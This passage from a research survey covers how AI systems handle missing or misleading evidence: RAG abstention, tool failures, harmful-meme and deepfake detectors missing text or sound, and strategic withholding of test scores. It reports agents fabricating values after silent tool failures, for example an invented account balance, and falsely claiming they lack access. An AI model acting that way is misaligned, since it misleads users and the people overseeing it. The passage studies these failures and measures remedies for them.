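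Telling small models to abstain works poorly. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models, with between 135 million and 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0 to 99.3% of questions with insufficient passages, and refused up to 29.7% of questions with sufficient passages. Their alternative, RINSE, checks the question and passages before the model writes anything. Given a sufficient and an insufficient version of the same case, RINSE ranked them correctly 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a frontier model asked to judge sufficiency directly.

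Newer frontier models do better on standard tests such as SQuAD 2.0, which asks questions about short passages, including some that the passages can't answer. In *SAGE-QA* (2026), frontier models answered 8.5 to 11.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 28.9 to 51.1% for open models without extra training.

A harder test uses facts too new for both the model and its documents. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) asked 27 models about additions to the video game Minecraft, but let them search only older pages of the game's wiki. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides; the correct answer was 4. The pages described leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, but not copper. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B answered that the item did not exist and would provide 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B, given no passages,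 made up a value of 8.

Thakur and colleagues count only a reply like Gemma's as a correct abstention, since a model can't infer from old documents that something doesn't exist now. By this measure, neither larger nor more recent models were reliably better. Without search, eight of the 13 models that could be compared with and without reasoning did worse when they reasoned before answering, mostly because they began to deny that the item existed.

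After one search, models correctly abstained more often in 38 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. This contrasts with the earlier finding that passages make models less likely to abstain. A list of the known kinds of armor may make missing information unusually easy to notice, but the models and instructions also differed.

When models could search up to two more times, correct abstention fell in 30 of the 40 combinations, and accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed (68.5% to 69.3%). This is a concern for systems that keep searching until they have enough information, such as the one that Rashtchian and Juan (2026) describe in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*. Longer documents can also make models more likely to invent information. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), GLM-4.6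 invented information about non-existent entities 10.2% of the time with shorter contexts and 78.6% with longer ones. The rate rose at least somewhat for most models, but fell for Qwen3-Next-80B.

### A misleading passage

A false passage can count as sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition, because it can support a plausible answer. A model that checks only whether the passages answer the question then has no basis for abstaining.

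Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 532 questions from two collections. In one condition, Setiawan replaced the correct answer in a passage with a wrong one and gave the models this passage with four others that were on topic but did not contain the answer. For example, one question asked who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", and Setiawan changed only the name in the correct passage, from Tami Lynn to "Anne Archer". In a comparison condition, all five passages lacked the answer.

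When the answer was missing and the prompt told the models to abstain if the context was insufficient, they answered at most 1% of the questions. With the false passage, they answered 41.6% on average. The table compares this prompt with four other methods.

| Method | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with correct passages |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from the context, no mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
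| Abstain if the context is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Reason about sufficiency, then decide | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Abstain if memory gives a different answer | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the answer from memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

The two methods that use memory have the model answer first from the passages and then without them, and the comparison counts only if the second answer is confident. Both stop far more false answers, but they also discard many correct ones because the memory of such small models is unreliable. They also fail when the model's memory agrees with the false passage.

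Across all five methods, the models gave 2,350 answers after receiving a misleading passage. Of these, 59.6% repeated the planted entity, 36.2% gave another wrong answer, and 4.3% gave the correct answer from memory. The last figure is low partly because the models answered just 12.0% of these questions correctly without passages. Setiawan counts every answer as a failure, but if a model can't recall the singer and nothing in its input contradicts "Anne Archer", it has little basis for rejecting the passage. Even an ideal observer would follow the passage unless it had information about the source.

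Fasolino's model knew most of the answers, but this did little to protect it from false passages. Fasolino altered up to three of the retrieved passages, for example to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid. Among questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passages, it failed on 35.7% with one altered passage, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. Many of these failures were refusals. With three altered passages, the model abstained in 62.9% of all runs and repeated a false value in 15.2%. Some replies quoted the false value and then called the context insufficient, so a refusal doesn't prove that the model noticed the falsehood. An instruction to answer only from the context reduces guessing when evidence is missing, but it also discourages the model from checking the context against its memory.

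### Tools that fail without an error

Models usually follow a tool's result once they have called it. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 tasks in which the tool returned a value that contradicted what a model would probably remember. The best model, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used its result properly in 86.3% of tasks, and the worst, Llama-3.1-8B, did so in 47.3%. Most models failed mainly by not calling the tool. Apart from two Llama models, none ignored the tool's result in more than 5.5% of tasks. A model that accepts surprising values from a working tool may also accept them from a broken one.

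In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what models do when a tool never returns a usable value. They wrote 1,024 queries about fictional internal systems in 16 fields, including banking, flights and medical results. Each query asked for an exact value that only the tool could supply. The model had to call the tool, and every retry returned the same unusable payload. The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 688 queries that asked for something the tool was designed to provide.

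One of the queries asks for the balance of account ACCT-88213-K. It can lead to an invented answer in four steps:

1. The system prompt tells the model to base its answer on the value that the tool returns.
2. The model calls the account tool with the correct account number.
3. The tool returns the status "ok", but the field for the value contains "#Zx!!".
4. The model replies that the current balance is $4,182.30.

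The figure isn't in the payload, and the model can't supply the balance of a fictional account from memory. It has only a general idea of what bank balances look like, while the status and the prompt both suggest that a value is available. An honest reply would say that the account service returned an unreadable value.

Sethi and colleagues also count it as a fabrication if the model gives "#Zx!!" as the balance. If the model instead claims it has no access to account balances, they call this an unfaithful refusal, because the tool provides that access. The table shows the share of replies that were fabrications or unfaithful refusals.

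| Result of the call | Neutral prompt | Prompt to use the tool's value |
|---|---|---|
| Value redacted | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Value corrupted | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Information out of date | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Needed field absent | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Empty result | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Cut off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Server error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| All failures | 10.2% | 14.1% |

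Only the server errors and timeouts came with an error status, and the model almost always reported those honestly. It did worst when the field contained something unusable. The rates for redacted and corrupted values may overstate the danger to users, because users can spot a reply that repeats "[REDACTED]" or "#Zx!!" much more easily than a made-up balance.

Three other models also fabricated more when prompted to use the tool's value. The increase was 6.2 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, 15.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 17.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 5.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sethi and colleagues also examined the standard prompts of nine software frameworks for building agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps). None of the prompts included instructions for handling a tool failure. With the prompt from CrewAI, one of the nine frameworks, 24.7% of replies were dishonest,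 though this figure comes from a simpler version of the test.

### Naming a failure state

The most effective remedy was an added instruction to begin each reply with a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED. It lowered the rate of dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.9%. Adding an instruction to verify the payload, without a way to report failure, lowered the rate only to 6.5%. Replacing the instruction to use the tool's value with one to verify it lowered the rate to 4.5%. Under CrewAI's prompt, the status line lowered the rate from 28.3% to 6.1% on the eight fields the researchers had set aside for testing.

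Sethi and colleagues attribute the difference to the named failure state, but the instruction also listed what counts as a failure, including null values, redacted placeholders and unreadable text, which may have helped too. A more serious limitation is that every payload in the test was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. The test therefore didn't measure how often the instruction would make a model reject good data. This effect can be substantial. In Setiawan's results, the instruction to abstain reduced the rate of answers from correct passages from 91.7% to 79.3%.

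### Partial data and silent ingestion

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) built 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and made a chosen tool call fail. The nine kinds of fault included timeouts, denied permissions and partial results. Every task had another route to the answer, so agents had a chance to recover. The table shows the outcomes of 2,100 runs with faults. In an honest failure, the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result.

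| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

The better agents were not always more honest. Claude Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often.

The kind of fault mattered more than the model. When the agents lacked permission to read a file, 78.1% of runs ended in honest failure and 15.3% in fabrication. When they received only partial results, 38.3% of runs ended in fabrication. One agent added up the half of the rows it had received and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true total was $48,750. The 38.3% rate probably understates the risk, because the fault left the data unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred.

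In Sethi and colleagues' test, by contrast, truncated payloads caused few fabrications. The cut came before the requested value, so the value was visibly missing, whereas in the revenue task enough rows remained to produce a total.

Kaynar and colleagues made the same calls fail in different ways to test the effect of the content they returned. The agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a message that the data were unavailable. The researchers call the underlying problem silent ingestion, in which an agent accepts faulty data when it first receives them and builds its answer on them. When a call returned partial or malformed data, the agents repeated it at most once in 91% of runs.

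Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall when agents didn't write out their reasoning. An instruction never to invent values lowered the overall rate to 13.7%, but not the rate for partial results, which went from 38% to 40%. An agent that doesn't detect the missing rows won't apply the instruction.

### Checking answers against tool outputs

Kaynar and colleagues also added a supervising system. Once an error has appeared, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each step and can suggest a correction. Before the agent submits its answer, a grounding check written in ordinary code extracts the main values from the answer and fails if none of them appears in any tool output. For sums, averages and counts, the code repeats the calculation from the rows the agent retrieved. The stronger model then checks whether the answer still addresses the original question. If any check fails, the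 agent can revise its answer once.

With this system, correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the final check by the model, the figures were 54.7% and 13.4%. The step-by-step advice probably accounts for part of the gain, so the grounding check's share is unclear. Using code seems to matter, because in an earlier version a model simply judged whether the answer was fabricated, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

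The system helped much less with partial results, lowering fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The step-by-step review starts only after a visible error, which a shortened table doesn't produce. The grounding check also misses the problem, because $32,000 is the correct sum of the rows the agent received.

### Errors, empty results and plausible wrong values

An explicit error gives no information about the requested value, but it makes the failure obvious. The agent can retry after a timeout, look for another source if it lacks permission, and report the failure if neither works.

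An empty search result can mean that the record doesn't exist or that the search missed it. Suppose a record is as likely to exist as not. If the search finds 95% of existing records, an empty result leaves a 5% chance that the record exists. If a misspelled name lowers the search's success rate to 60%, that chance rises to 29%. The agent should therefore check its query before concluding that there is no record. It also shouldn't turn "no rows" into a balance of zero, which Sethi and colleagues count as a fabrication.

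A plausible wrong value gives the agent no reason to retry or abstain. Under the additive rule for combining evidence, the value counts as strong evidence for the wrong answer. The agent needs other information, such as the expected number of rows or a second source, to detect the error, just as a car needs another sensor to tell whether its camera or its LiDAR is wrong.

Changes to the tools can supply some of this information. Sethi and colleagues suggest turning silent failures into explicit errors before the payload reaches the model. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a tool collection called ToolUniverse, recommends passing each tool's known limitations to the agent and keeping them visible in the final output. Both measures depend on someone knowing about the fault or software detecting it, so neither would expose a well-formed passage or payload that an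 attacker had secretly rewritten.

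## Detectors of harmful memes and deepfakes with text or sound missing

Online platforms use automated detectors to find harmful memes and deepfakes. Detecting a harmful meme can require both its text and its image, because a caption and a picture that are harmless separately can be offensive together. For example, "You belong here" is friendly over a photograph of a classroom but cruel over one of a rubbish dump. Detecting a deepfake can require both video and sound, because a forger may replace only the face or only the voice, and a detector without sound cannot detect a forged voice.

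A detector can miss a harmful or forged post, or it can raise a false alarm about a legitimate one. Most of the research reports scores that mix the two errors. One is the F1 score,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of harmful posts the detector catches, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Another is the AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random harmful post a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

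### Transformers with most of the text removed

Ma, Ren and colleagues (2022) ran an early test in *Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?* They trained ViLT, a transformer that processes words and pieces of an image together, to identify film genres from posters and plot descriptions, dishes from photographs and text, and hateful memes from pictures and captions. All the training examples were complete, but 70% of the test examples had no text. The table gives F1 scores for films, accuracy for food and AUC for memes.

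| Dataset | All text | 30% of text | Relative loss | Trained on images alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films (MM-IMDb) | 55.3 | 31.2 | 43.6% | 35.0 |
| Food (UPMC Food-101) | 91.9 | 65.9 | 28.3% | 71.5 |
| Hateful Memes | 70.2 | 60.2 | 14.2% | 56.3 |

When text was missing, the model did worse on films and food than one that had never used text. Its relative loss was smallest on Hateful Memes, where it still beat the image-only model. Ma and colleagues attribute this to neither channel dominating in that dataset. Its designers added harmless memes that defeat detectors relying on one channel, so a model trained on captions alone scored only 58.3. On films, a text-only model scored 52.5, close to the full model's score, and the full model had learned to depend on text.

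The relative losses make the meme result look better than it is. Because guessing gives an AUC of 50%, the meme detector lost about half its advantage over chance. Its score also includes the 30% of memes that still had captions. When no meme had a caption, the AUC was 54.9%, slightly below the image-only model's 56.3%. The AUC doesn't show whether the detector missed more hateful memes or flagged more harmless ones.

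As a remedy, Ma and colleagues trained one model to answer from the image, from the text and from both, minimizing the sum of the three losses. They also searched for the best layer at which to combine image and text. With only 10% of the text available, the score rose from 23.1 to 37.3 on films and from 58.4 to 73.3 on food, but only from 58.0 to 59.6 on memes. The small gain on memes is unsurprising, since the picture alone often doesn't reveal whether a meme is hateful.

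### When an extra training channel hurts

Sui and colleagues found a similar weakness when they removed images and kept the text, and they looked for its cause in the models' weights. Each layer of a network responds more strongly to some directions in its input than to others. They compared the k strongest directions in a layer of a model trained on text and images, V_TI, with those in the matching layer of a text-only model, V_T. The average angle between them is

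θ = (1/k) Σ_i arccos σ_i(V_TIᵀ V_T)

where σ_i is the i-th singular value of the matrix product. The angle is zero if both layers respond most strongly to the same set of directions.

Models with larger angles in the layers that combine text and images lost more performance when the images were missing. The correlation was 0.91 across the 27 combinations of model design and dataset, after adjusting for differences in scale between model families. The largest loss was on SNLI-VE, a test of whether a picture supports a sentence, where the angle was about 16 degrees in a layer where text and images interact and less than 2 degrees in the final classifier. Losing a channel therefore seems to hurt most when training has reorganised the layers that combine it with the others.

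The correlation alone doesn't prove this, because the measured loss partly reflects missing information that only the image contained. A task that needs the image, such as SNLI-VE, could produce both a large angle and a large loss. Stronger support comes from an experiment in which rotating the directions in a single layer towards those of the text-only model improved performance without images and largely preserved performance with them. But the method requires a matching text-only model, and an operator who has one could switch to it whenever the image is missing.

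### Harmful memes at each level of text

A meme's text is usually part of the picture, so a platform needs optical character recognition (OCR) software to extract it. *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning* (Breiteneder, Masoudian and colleagues, 2026) reports word error rates of 52%, 55% and 81% for three OCR programs tested on memes. People who post harmful memes may also obscure the text on purpose.

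Breiteneder and colleagues then compared four detectors on memes about COVID-19. At 30% text, for example, 30% of the test memes had both text and picture and the rest had only the picture. The table shows F1 scores for separating harmful from harmless memes.

| Memes with text | MOMENTA | MMBT | VisualBERT | Shared network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80.8 | 78.0 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| 90% | 77.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 75.6 |
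| 70% | 70.4 | 71.0 | 71.2 | 71.7 |
| 50% | 63.5 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 68.1 |
| 30% | 55.7 | 61.0 | 61.2 | 65.3 |
| 10% | 43.0 | 57.0 | 55.0 | 61.0 |
| 0% | 38.1 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 59.1 |

MOMENTA, a harmful-meme detector, did best with complete text, but its performance dropped the most without it. The new method, in the last column, did best once 30% of the memes had lost their text. It uses CLIP, a pretrained model that converts text and images into comparable vectors. The same small network then scores the text vector and the image vector separately for every class. The method adds the two sets of scores, or uses just one set if the text or image is missing.

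This design resembles the additive rule for combining evidence. To test how much the design matters, Breiteneder and colleagues built a version that merges the two vectors before the network processes them. With all the text, the merged version scored 80.8, compared with 78.7 for separate processing, but its score fell to 17.3 with 10% of the text.

Separate processing can't capture harm that lies only in the pairing of picture and caption, because it just adds a score for each. Suppose that caption A is harmful with picture 1 but not with picture 2, and caption B is harmful with picture 2 but not with picture 1. The detector would have to give A1 and B2 positive totals and A2 and B1 negative totals. That is impossible, because A1 and B2 together contain the same four scores as A2 and B1 together, so their totals must add up to the same number. The small loss with complete text suggests that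 few memes in this collection depend on such pairings, or that MOMENTA and the merged version didn't detect many of them either.

The researchers also had both models sort memes into three grades of harm instead of two, using text from PaddleOCR, the most accurate of the three OCR programs. This text lowered MOMENTA's F1 score from 52.1 to 40.8 and the shared network's from 54.2 to 50.0. Without any text, MOMENTA fell much further, to 16.6, but the shared network scored 51.1, slightly higher than with the garbled text.

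Breiteneder and colleagues don't report misses and false alarms separately, but the lowest scores suggest many misses. If F1 refers to the harmful class, as it usually does, and a third of the memes are harmful, then a score of 17.3 means the merged version missed at least 70% of the harmful ones, however many false alarms it raised.

On a second collection, of political memes, the shared network's F1 score fell only slightly, from 67.5 with all the text to 66.3 with none. The score may have held steady because the network flagged nearly every meme, harmless ones included. If half the memes are harmful, a detector that flags every meme scores 66.7. The reported scores aren't enough to rule this out.

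Dependence on text may also affect other safety filters. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *ProGuard* that existing models that screen AI systems' inputs and outputs often handle risks in text better than risks in images. They attribute this to training data that contain more text, and they built a dataset of 87,000 examples balanced across text, images and combinations of the two.

### Deepfake detection without sound

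*Leave No Stone Unturned* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes HAVIC, a deepfake detector that first learns from real videos how faces and voices normally fit together. It does this by reconstructing hidden parts of the picture and sound, matching short segments of one to the other, and predicting general features of each from the other. It then trains on FakeAVCeleb, a standard dataset of real and manipulated clips, to detect forgeries.

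HAVIC also has a separate picture classifier, which Peng and colleagues used when they removed the sound. Two other detectors, AVFF and PIA, can't run without a sound track, so the team gave them a silent one. The table shows the AUC with and without sound.

| Detector | FakeAVCeleb | KoDF | HiFi-AVDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAVIC | 99.9 → 98.1 | 98.9 → 93.7 | 75.8 → 61.4 |
| AVFF | 99.1 → 86.5 | 95.5 → 78.4 | 65.3 → 55.3 |
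| PIA | 99.8 → 90.3 | 95.0 → 85.9 | 66.4 → 55.8 |

Without sound, HAVIC's performance fell less than its rivals' on the first two datasets. This may be partly because HAVIC has a classifier for video with missing sound, while the rivals had to process an unfamiliar silent track. On HiFi-AVDF, which contains clips from recent video generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, HAVIC lost more than half of its margin over chance, so its robustness to missing sound applies mainly to older kinds of forgery.

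The accuracy figures for FakeAVCeleb suggest that removing the sound mainly made the detectors miss fakes. The dataset has 39 fakes for every real clip. If the test set has the same mix, false alarms can make up at most 2.5% of all answers. Without sound, AVFF was wrong on 15.1% of clips and PIA on 12.8%, so most of their errors must have been missed fakes. HAVIC was wrong on only 3.4%, so the split between its misses and false alarms is less certain. Some misses were unavoidable, because a clip with a forged voice and a real picture contains no forgery once the sound is gone. Peng and colleagues report no figures that separate misses from false alarms on the other two datasets.

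### A silent opening that identifies the fakes

Detectors may learn cues from sound that have nothing to do with forgery. In the FakeAVCeleb dataset, clips with a fake voice begin with a short silence that real clips lack. *DeepFake Doctor* (Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach, 2025) credits this discovery to Boldisor and colleagues and shows that the silence occurs with every type of manipulation that includes fake audio.

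Klemt and colleagues built a simple detector called SIMBA to measure the effect of the silence at the start of clips. They tested it on clips with a real picture and a fake voice, a combination they had left out of its training. One version had an AUC of 99.98% on the original clips, but this fell to 53.7%, close to chance, when the researchers cut off the silent opening. The voice was still fake throughout, so the detector had been relying on the silence instead of evidence of forgery.

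Two other versions fell from 74.3% to 38.7% and from 92.7% to 47.6%, but a fourth fell only from 99.98% to 96.4%, so a detector that can use the silence doesn't always depend on it. Starting each training clip at a random point removed most of the problem, because few training clips then included the opening. Versions trained this way lost between 0.9 and 4.1 percentage points when the silence was removed.

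A forger could evade the detector by trimming the start of a clip. The detector could also mistake a real recording that begins with a pause for a fake. Klemt and colleagues report only the AUC, so the size of each effect is unknown.

The artefact also complicates the results for HAVIC and its rivals, which all trained on FakeAVCeleb. Removing the sound from that dataset may have removed the silent opening along with genuine evidence. KoDF is a better test because its sound is always real, so a silent opening can't identify its fakes. The detectors also performed worse without sound on KoDF, which suggests that they use sound legitimately, perhaps by comparing the voice with the lip movements.

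### Models that barely use the sound

*MOZAIC* (Raza, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset designed to limit such shortcuts. Every sound track begins with the same 50 milliseconds of silence and a short fade-in. Real voices also pass through the software that generates the waveform of the fake ones, so traces of that software don't reveal which voices are fake. A simple classifier that identified fakes from the start of the sound had an AUC of 74% before the openings were made uniform and 57% afterwards. Chance is 50%, so the openings still differ slightly between real and fake voices.

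Raza and colleagues asked five general-purpose models, without extra training, to decide whether the picture, the voice, both or neither was fake in a set of clips. Each clip appeared in four versions, one for each possible answer. The researchers then repeated the test without sound and told the models that the sound was missing. Accuracy changed by at most 3.5 percentage points and rose slightly for three of the five models.

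The change was small because the models hardly used the sound even when they had it. With both picture and sound, they judged the voice correctly between 48.9% and 52.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. Gemini 3.8 Flash did use the picture, judging it correctly 64.0% of the time with sound and 59.4% without. Qwen3-Omni judged the voice correctly 51.8% of the time with the picture and 58.6% without, which suggests that the picture interfered with its judgment of the voice.

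Detectors trained for the task do much better. One of them, PE-AV, chose the right answer from the four options for 98.4% of clips. Its F1 score fell from 98.6 to 76.9 when it was tested on a face-swapping program that wasn't in its training data, so it too seems to rely partly on cues specific to certain forgery tools. Raza and colleagues didn't test the trained detectors without sound.

For four of the untrained models, the table shows how often each one flagged a completely real clip (a false alarm) and how often it called a manipulated clip completely real (a miss) when both channels were present.

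| Model | False alarms on real clips | Missed: fake voice only | Missed: fake picture only | Missed: both fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.7% | 54.2% | 31.1% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35.3% | 59.5% | 34.6% | 32.4% |
| OmniVinci | 5.0% | 95.4% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| Ola | 99.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% |

The two Gemini models missed far more fakes when only the voice was forged. Neither OmniVinci nor Ola could tell real clips from manipulated ones. OmniVinci called nearly everything real, while Ola called nearly every picture fake.

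Raza and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for clips without sound, but on these clips four of the five models scored exactly 50.0% at judging the voice, the result of giving the same answer every time. If that answer was "real", which seems likely when a model has been told there is no sound, they missed every forged voice and raised no false alarms about real ones.

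## Applicants who hide the evidence a classifier wants

In most of the cases so far, evidence went missing for reasons unrelated to how the system would respond. But people who apply for a loan or a college place can choose what to leave out. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the SAT and the ACT, two admission tests for American colleges. At the time, most colleges required at least one. Many applicants took both, then decided whether to report both scores or only the better one. A college can't tell someone who hid a bad score from someone who took only one test.

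When data are missing by chance, a lender can use past records to estimate what a blank usually means. But if the lender starts to treat a blank income as an average income, people with low incomes have a reason to leave it blank, and the estimate becomes wrong. Which data are missing therefore depends on the classifier. The same can happen whenever the party being assessed controls what the assessor sees, such as when a monitor reads an AI system's written reasoning. Krishnaswamy and colleagues assume that applicants can hide a value but not falsify it, unlike an attacker who feeds false data to a car's sensor.

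Hiding information is a problem for the lender only if some applicants leave fields blank because they don't have the information. If every applicant had all the requested information, the lender could reject anyone who left something out.

### Five applicants and a blank

Suppose five applicants have test scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and the college wants to credit each with their true score. It counts a missing score as the average, 60. The applicants with 20 and 40 then hide their scores, which average 30. If the college counts missing scores as 30 the next year, the applicant with 40 does better by revealing theirs, and only the one with 20 still hides. Once the college counts a missing score as 20, nobody gains by hiding.

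Economists call this process unravelling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller of boxed apples who cannot lie. If the label guarantees at least six apples, buyers conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have guaranteed seven. If there is no label, they conclude the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number, even without competitors or a law requiring disclosure. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can report or conceal facts about a product, and describes the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism".

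Both results assume that the buyer knows the seller has the information. Milgrom points out that the buyer must, in effect, be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The seller then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer can't assume the worst about every omitted fact.

### How innocent blanks stop the process

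Two more applicants never took the test, and their ability averages 60. If the applicants with 20 and 40 also leave the score blank, the four average (20 + 40 + 60 + 60) / 4 = 45. When the college counts blanks as 45, the applicants with 20 and 40 still gain by hiding their scores and the one with 60 still gains by revealing, so the process stops there. The college is right about blanks on average, but the two applicants without scores lose an average of 15 points each, while the two who hide their scores gain 25 and 5.

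Smith, in the lecture notes *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the general formula, which comes from work by Dye in 1985 and by Jung and Kwon in 1988. The value P of a blank satisfies

P = [pμ + (1 − p) F(P) m(P)] / [p + (1 − p) F(P)]

where p is the share of people with nothing to disclose, μ is the overall average, F(P) is the share of existing scores below P, and m(P) is the average of those scores. In the example, p is 2/7, μ is 60, F(P) is 2/5 and m(P) is 30, which gives 45. For continuously distributed scores, there is exactly one solution. It is always below the average, and it rises as more people have nothing to disclose, so innocent blanks give cover to people with low scores.

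The process can also stop if revealing a score sets an applicant back, say by the equivalent of 15 points. The original applicants with scores of 20 and 40 can then both stay hidden and be rated at 30, because revealing the 40 would leave that applicant with only 25.

In *Strategic Disclosure of Test Scores*, McManus, Howell and Hurwitz (2023) studied 275,920 people with SAT scores who applied to 50 American colleges for entry in autumn 2021, when the pandemic had led most colleges to make scores optional. The researchers could see the scores that applicants withheld from colleges. Applicants tended to hide low scores, and the same person was more likely to hide a score from a college where it was relatively low. Among applicants with equal scores, those whose school grades suggested a lower score were more likely to reveal theirs.

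Applicants were also less likely to reveal low scores where the pandemic had reduced local testing more, as the theory predicts if applicants who couldn't take the test make a missing score less suspicious. But this was probably not the only reason applicants withheld scores. The colleges generally said that a missing score would not count against anyone, and applicants' choices varied with the wording. Admission decisions tended to favour low scorers who withheld their scores.

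### Truthful classifiers

Krishnaswamy and colleagues look for classifiers that give applicants no reason to hide anything. Let x be everything an applicant could report, and x′ the same application with some items left blank. The classifier f gives 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. It is truthful if

f(x) ≥ f(x′)

for every x and every x′ that the applicant could create by leaving items out. In other words, revealing more never leads to a worse outcome.

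A truthful classifier doesn't have to treat blanks as the worst possible case, but it must be as generous to applicants who reveal low scores as it is to those without scores. In the example with seven applicants, the college could count blanks as 45 and also count revealed scores of 20 and 40 as 45. Everyone would then get the same result as before without hiding anything.

The same conversion works for any classifier f. If f′(x) is the best outcome an applicant with x can get from f by hiding items, then f′ is truthful and leads to the same decisions as f. The conversion works because an applicant with more information can always hide enough to submit the same application as someone with less. This is a case of the revelation principle from economics, and it means we can consider only truthful classifiers without losing accuracy.

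The principle can fail for other kinds of manipulation. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2021) describes applicants who can make themselves look only slightly better than they are. Suppose a weak applicant can pass as average and an average one as strong, but a weak one can't pass as strong. A college that wants the average and strong applicants can get them by accepting only those who appear strong, because the average ones will exaggerate. No rule that leads applicants to report truthfully selects the same group. When the principle fails, finding the best rule is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

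### Three ways to build one

MINCUT finds the most accurate truthful classifier when the college knows how common each kind of application is and how many applicants of each kind deserve acceptance. Suppose 10 applicants have only a high ACT score, and 8 of them deserve a place. Another 20 have a high ACT score and a low SAT score, and 6 of them deserve one. The college would like to accept the first group and reject the second, which would mean 2 + 6 = 8 errors. But applicants in the second group can hide their SAT scores and join the first, which raises the errors to 16. Rejecting both groups is better because it causes 14 errors, although it turns away the 8 deserving applicants who have only a high ACT score.

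When there are many kinds of application, MINCUT represents each kind as a point in a network and cuts the network into an accepted part and a rejected part, choosing the cut that causes the fewest wrong decisions. Some links cannot be cut, which rules out rejecting an application but accepting a version of it with blanks. Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that the best cut gives the lowest possible error, and standard algorithms can find it quickly. Zhang and colleagues extend the method to more than two outcomes, such as rejection, a waiting list and acceptance, provided that all applicants rank the outcomes in the same order.

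In practice, the college has only a sample of past applicants, and MINCUT can overfit it. If two scores can take any value between 0 and 1, a new applicant will almost never match an earlier one, and MINCUT rejects everyone it can't match. Grouping the scores into a few ranges reduces the overfitting.

HILL-CLIMBING combines several simpler classifiers and accepts an applicant if at least one of them does. Each one uses a fixed set of items, such as the SAT score alone or both scores, and rejects any application that lacks one of those items. Hiding an item never helps, because it can only lead more of the classifiers to reject the applicant. Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that every truthful classifier can take this form.

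During training, the method updates one classifier at a time, using only the past applicants whom all the others reject, because the update can't change the outcome for anyone another classifier already accepts. If each update finds the best classifier for the remaining applicants, the total error never rises and training eventually stops, though the result may not be the best possible combination. The number of possible item sets doubles with every added item, reaching more than a million for 20 items, so the method has to use a small selection of them. Using fewer sets also gives a tighter bound on how much the error can grow on new applicants.

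Incentive-compatible logistic regression (IC-LR) can use many items at once. Ordinary logistic regression multiplies each of an applicant's values by a weight, adds up the results, and accepts the applicant if the total is high enough. IC-LR also makes all values zero or positive, counts a blank as zero, and resets any negative weight to zero after each training step, so leaving out an item can never raise the total.

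Because of this restriction, IC-LR can't directly use an item that counts against an applicant, such as debt. One solution is to replace the debt with a fixed maximum minus the debt, so that a blank counts the same as the highest debt. Another is to split the values into ranges and give each range its own weight. IC-LR is always truthful, but unlike MINCUT, it isn't guaranteed to be the most accurate truthful classifier.

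### Results on credit data

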